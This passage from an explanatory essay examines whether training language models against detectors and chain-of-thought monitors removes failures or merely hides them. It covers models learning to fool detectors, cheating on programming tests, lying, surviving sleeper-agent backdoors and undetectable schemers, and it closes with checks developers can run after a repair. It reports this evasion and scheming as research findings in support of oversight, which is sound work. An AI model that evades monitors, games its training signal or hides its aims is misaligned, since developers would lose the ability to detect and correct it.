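If a gradient passes through the detector, training can directly adjust the model's activations to lower the detector's score. The tweet encoder could do this while predicting emojis as well, or nearly as well, as before. REPO, the toxicity repair that best withstood retraining, also sends a gradient through its detector, but that detector is hard to evade without changing the text. The danger seems to come less from the gradient itself than from having a way to lower the score without changing the behaviour.

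Replacing the detector during training might close off such routes, but the evidence is mixed. Elazar and Goldberg tried restarting their adversary from random weights at intervals and giving it more layers, but neither change improved on their other methods. MANCE, which regularly trains a new probe, removed far more information, but it edits the activations of an already trained model instead of training an encoder.

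A model can also find a detector's mistakes through trial and error, as in reinforcement learning. Models did this with lies and with cheating on programming tests, but not in the hallucination experiment, even after millions of graded replies.

Trial and error is risky partly because it produces outputs on which nobody has tested the detector. The lie probe and the published detectors for adversarial images both had this weakness. Tramèr uses a hypothetical example to show how to spot an inflated claim. A detector with 90% robust accuracy at a budget of 8/255 would imply a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255, when the best real classifier had about 79%. The detector claim should be as surprising as the classifier claim, although it sounds more modest.

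The hallucination probe held up better, and still caught 56% of false claims when the system inserted corrections as the model wrote. Prasad and colleagues suggest sending claims that score near the probe's threshold to a checker that uses more compute. This could catch failures among those claims, but not failures that the probe scores as clearly harmless.

### What a repair leaves untouched

A strong KL penalty, which keeps a model's outputs close to those of a reference model, reduced lying because the reference model was mostly honest. This can't explain the hallucination result, where the reference model changed partway through training. Staying close to the original model can also preserve a failure. GPT-2's toxicity was easy to restore after preference training, and backdoor repairs that moved the weights further tended to last longer.

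Triggers rarely appear in ordinary training, which is a good but incomplete explanation for why the sleeper agents kept their backdoors. Training models to talk like pirates temporarily stopped most backdoors without using the trigger. Having many failures in the training data can also make things worse if the detector misses enough of them for the model to learn which ones escape detection.

Steering also works only if the variable it changes affects the behaviour. In the triage study by Basu and colleagues, the activations predicted whether a patient was in danger better than they predicted whether the model would report the danger. The probe that separated hazards from harmless messages had an AUROC of 0.982, compared with 0.814 for the direction that separated reported hazards from missed ones.

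A model may also recognise a possible emergency but set the bar for urgent care too high. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) distinguishes such errors of judgement from failures to recognise an emergency, and notes that tests of a model's default answers can't separate the two. Suppose that missing an emergency is nine times as bad as a false alarm. Urgent care is then the better recommendation whenever

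chance of an emergency × 9 > chance of no emergency × 1

which means whenever the chance of an emergency is above 10%. A model that waits until the chance is above 50% needs a lower threshold, and better medical knowledge alone would not provide one.

Repairs that work on text depend less on whether the detected variable causes the behaviour. A toxicity classifier outside the model does not measure the causes inside it, but filtering with the classifier still made the text less toxic to human readers.

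No single explanation covers all eight cases. For repairs that retrain a model, most of the evidence fits two conditions for removing a behaviour rather than hiding it. Training has to change the response in the situations where the failure occurs, and behaving correctly has to be an easier way to improve the training score than evading detection. Rewards, access to the detector, the detector's errors and the KL penalty all affect the second condition.

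### Discarding models instead of training them

Developers can avoid much of the pressure on models to evade a detector by using it only to reject finished models, not to train them. Matt MacDermott argued in 2025 that these two uses are very different. The 2026 forum post *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* summarises the argument with a simple example.

Suppose a developer has many ideas for training a model, and 10% of them produce an aligned model. A test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones. Out of 100 models, 9 of the 10 aligned ones pass, and so do 9 of the 90 misaligned ones. If the developer discards every model that fails and tries another idea, the first model to pass has a 50% chance of being aligned. Since 18% of models pass, getting one that passes takes about 5.6 attempts on average.

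Now suppose the developer adds a penalty for failing the test, and a small change to a misaligned model's weights is enough to make it pass. Training may then turn the 81 misaligned models that would have failed into misaligned models that pass. Nearly every model would then pass, but only about 10% of them would be aligned. Discarding a model that fails avoids this because the next attempt does not start from its weights, so training never adjusts a model to pass the test.

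The 10% figure is an assumption about how easily training can fool the test. None of the eight cases compares the two approaches on whole models. In the lying experiment, labels from a sensitive probe made the model more honest, so training on a detector can increase the share of good models.

Discarding models also has a hidden drawback, because misaligned models that pass the test make up a larger share of those that remain. In the example, they are 9% of all models but 50% of the accepted ones. *When should we train against a scheming monitor?* analyses a similar effect in training. It divides models into aligned models and schemers, which are misaligned models that hide their aims, and separates the schemers a monitor can detect from those it can't. Suppose 60% of models are aligned, 30% are detectable schemers and 10% are undetectable schemers. If training removes all the detectable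 schemers without otherwise favouring either remaining type, the aligned share rises to 86%, but the undetectable share also rises to 14%.

To keep the undetectable share at 10%, training would have to produce nine aligned models for each undetectable schemer, up from six. In general, it has to multiply that ratio by at least

1 + (share of detectable schemers / share of aligned models)

which is 1.5 here. The more training runs produce detectable schemers, the larger this factor becomes. A high rate of detection across runs is therefore a reason for caution about training on the monitor. As a commenter pointed out, restarting training whenever the monitor finds a schemer has the same effect as the perfect filter in this model. Discarding models therefore carries this risk too, although it does not teach a particular model to evade the monitor.

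### Objections to the 50% figure

Attempts are rarely independent, because the ideas usually all come from the same people and share the same mistakes. Suppose there is a 50% chance that 20% of the ideas work and a 50% chance that none do. The average is still 10%, and a model that passes on the first attempt still has a 50% chance of being aligned. But each failure makes it more likely that none of the ideas work. If the first pass comes on the eleventh attempt, the chance that the model is aligned is only 19%. A developer who always continues until a model passes ends up with an aligned one 35% of the time.

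The share of aligned models may also be much lower than 10%. If only 1% of ideas work, a model that passes the same test has about an 8% chance of being aligned. If aligned models are only twice as likely as misaligned ones to pass, passing raises the chance from 1% to just 2%. A second test helps if its errors are independent of the first one's. In the original example, adding one of the same quality would raise the chance from 50% to 90%, but finding a model that passes both would take about 11 attempts on average, and few developers could afford to discard ten large models.

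The cost is one reason to train on some tests after all. For any method of training,

odds that an accepted model is aligned = odds before the test × (pass rate of aligned models / pass rate of misaligned models)

Training on a test may make aligned and misaligned models equally likely to pass, so that passing no longer helps tell them apart. But it may also make models more likely to be aligned. If it raised the share of aligned models from 10% to 60%, the developer would do better to train on the test and accept the first model than to use the test only to discard failures, which would leave a 50% chance that the accepted model is aligned. MacDermott's example shows what happens when training only teaches models to pass. Whether training on a particular test does only that is an empirical question.

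### The dispute over training on monitors

Some writers want a rule that doesn't depend on answering this question for each detector. In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) argues that developers should train only on a model's final output, never on the process that produced it or on any technique for examining that process. Developers use these techniques to detect misbehaviour, and Mowshowitz thinks training on them teaches the model to defeat them just when developers need them most.

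Mowshowitz considers the rule hard to follow, because any use of a monitor's findings can influence later models. Even fixing only the flaws a monitor finds may favour misbehaviour it can't find. Developers also have commercial reasons to break the rule. Training away visible signs of trouble makes a product look better, and customers like to see a model's reasoning, which encourages developers to make it presentable.

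Developers can break the rule without meaning to. Cundy and Gleave point out that showing human raters an alarm based on a lie probe amounts to the method they studied, because the alarm affects the labels. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, technical errors exposed the chain of thought (CoT) of several Claude models to training signals, and one error went unnoticed for a long time. A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes before its answer. Following the rule may not be enough, as *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* reports that training on outputs alone can make this reasoning harder to monitor.

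The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that build advanced models, gives more flexible advice in its *Issue Brief* (2026). It recommends that developers prefer not to train reasoning to "look nice", all else equal. It also declines to recommend publishing the reasoning, because that would create pressure to tidy it up. But it accepts that other considerations may outweigh this advice. For example, rewarding good reasoning steps might improve safety enough to justify making the reasoning less useful for monitoring.

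*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* rejects a blanket rule. All alignment training relies on imperfect measures of good behaviour, including people's ratings of outputs, so the post argues that the practical question is which measures to train on and which to keep for evaluation. It quotes Neel Nanda, a co-author of the programming experiments, who sees no fundamental reason to allow training on behaviour while forbidding it on a model's internals. He is more worried about regularly retraining a probe during training than about using a fixed one. Training against a fixed probe may leave the information in a form that a new probe can detect, while repeatedly retraining the probe may teach the model not to represent it in any easily detectable form.

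Bronson Schoen, also quoted there, replies that the key issue is having a held-out detector. After training on behaviour, developers can still check the reasoning and then the activations. After training on activations, they have no earlier stage to check, and good behaviour might just mean the activations have become misleading. Schoen also expects companies to adopt a useful technique unless someone proves that it hides failures, which puts the burden of proof on the wrong side. Nanda answers that internals offer many kinds of test, so one can still work after another stops working.

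The experiments support parts of both positions. After training with fixed toxicity probes, new probes could still detect toxicity well. But in the programming experiments, training on one language-model detector also made three detectors that weren't used in training less accurate. Holding a detector out of training is therefore useful only if its errors differ enough from those of the detector used in training.

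The two sides disagree more about how strictly to apply this requirement than about the requirement itself. In a comment on the post, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, sees no strong reason in principle to train on behaviour but not on reasoning. But Kokotajlo insists that developers keep at least one test and never train on it or anything similar. The post's author would consider training on every available detector if they were diverse enough, but this would leave developers with no independent way to learn whether the training had worked.

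### Four checks after a repair

Developers can distinguish removal, signal loss and suppression by combining four checks.

| Check | If it finds the failure | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Observe the behaviour directly | The failure remains, whatever the training detector's score | The failure is rare in the situations tested |
| Run a held-out detector | The first detector may have lost its signal, or the new alarms may be false | This supports removal, unless both detectors miss the same cases |
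| Train a new detector on the repaired model | The information is still there, which may or may not be a problem | That type of detector can't find the information, but another might |
| Try to bring the behaviour back | The repair only suppressed it, if it returns faster than a clean model learns it | This supports removal, more strongly if the attempt was thorough |

Direct observation of the model's outputs comes first because the other checks are hard to interpret without it. People can compare claims with reliable sources, or a program can check whether code solves the problem. Rarer failures require larger samples. If 100 outputs contain no failures, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, since a model with that rate would produce 100 good outputs in a row about 5% of the time. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% with the same confidence takes about 3,000 outputs without a failure. The sample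 should also include situations that the repair did not cover, and ideally ones that the model can't recognise as tests.

Developers should also check whether training changed anything else. Prasad and colleagues compared the next-word probabilities of their original and trained models. The probabilities differed by 10% to 20% more on false claims than on true ones, which suggests that training mostly affected the intended behaviour. The result varied considerably between runs.

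A held-out detector can check far more outputs than people can read. It should be trained on different data from the detector used in training, and preferably take a different kind of input, such as text instead of activations. Developers also need enough examples to set its threshold. Cundy and Gleave had about 300 validation examples but would have needed thousands to distinguish between thresholds with false-positive rates below roughly 0.1%. To test whether two detectors share weaknesses, developers can train a test model against one and measure how much accuracy the other loses on the remaining failures. *When should we train against a scheming monitor?* suggests a similar experiment but warns that the results may not carry over to other situations.

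If the held-out detector raises alarms where the original one does not, people should read the flagged outputs. If some are real failures, the original detector has become less reliable. If the outputs are harmless, the held-out detector may be wrong, as when toxicity classifiers flagged harmless text about minority groups.

The new detector in the third check should be trained on the repaired model's activations and tested on fresh examples. Elazar and Goldberg describe reusing the adversary's tweets as the worst case for a new classifier, because the encoder had learned to hide race in those same tweets. Nonlinear detectors are also worth trying, in case the repair worked only against linear ones.

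If few failures remain, developers can get enough activations by running old examples through the repaired model. They can also run the same text through the original model, as in the programming experiments, to see whether the activations have shifted. A new detector that works is clearly a bad sign only if the failure was storing the information at all, as when a hiring system stores applicants' race.

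As a last check, developers can remove any special instructions, then fine-tune a copy of the model, first on harmless text and then on a few examples of the failure. They need a clean model for comparison, because almost any model can learn a bad behaviour from enough examples. If the failure returns in the repaired model after training that has little effect on the clean one, the repair left part of the old mechanism in place. Such a model might be safe enough to offer through a company's own interface, where users can't change the weights, but not to release publicly.

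These checks lose some of their value each time a developer changes the repair in response to them. If a misaligned model has a 10% chance of passing a final test, there is an 88% chance that at least one of 20 such models will pass. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* points to a proposal by Beren Millidge to examine models more strictly the more rounds of fine-tuning they have gone through, much as statisticians demand stronger evidence when they test many hypotheses. Developers can also keep one check for the end and abandon the model if it fails.
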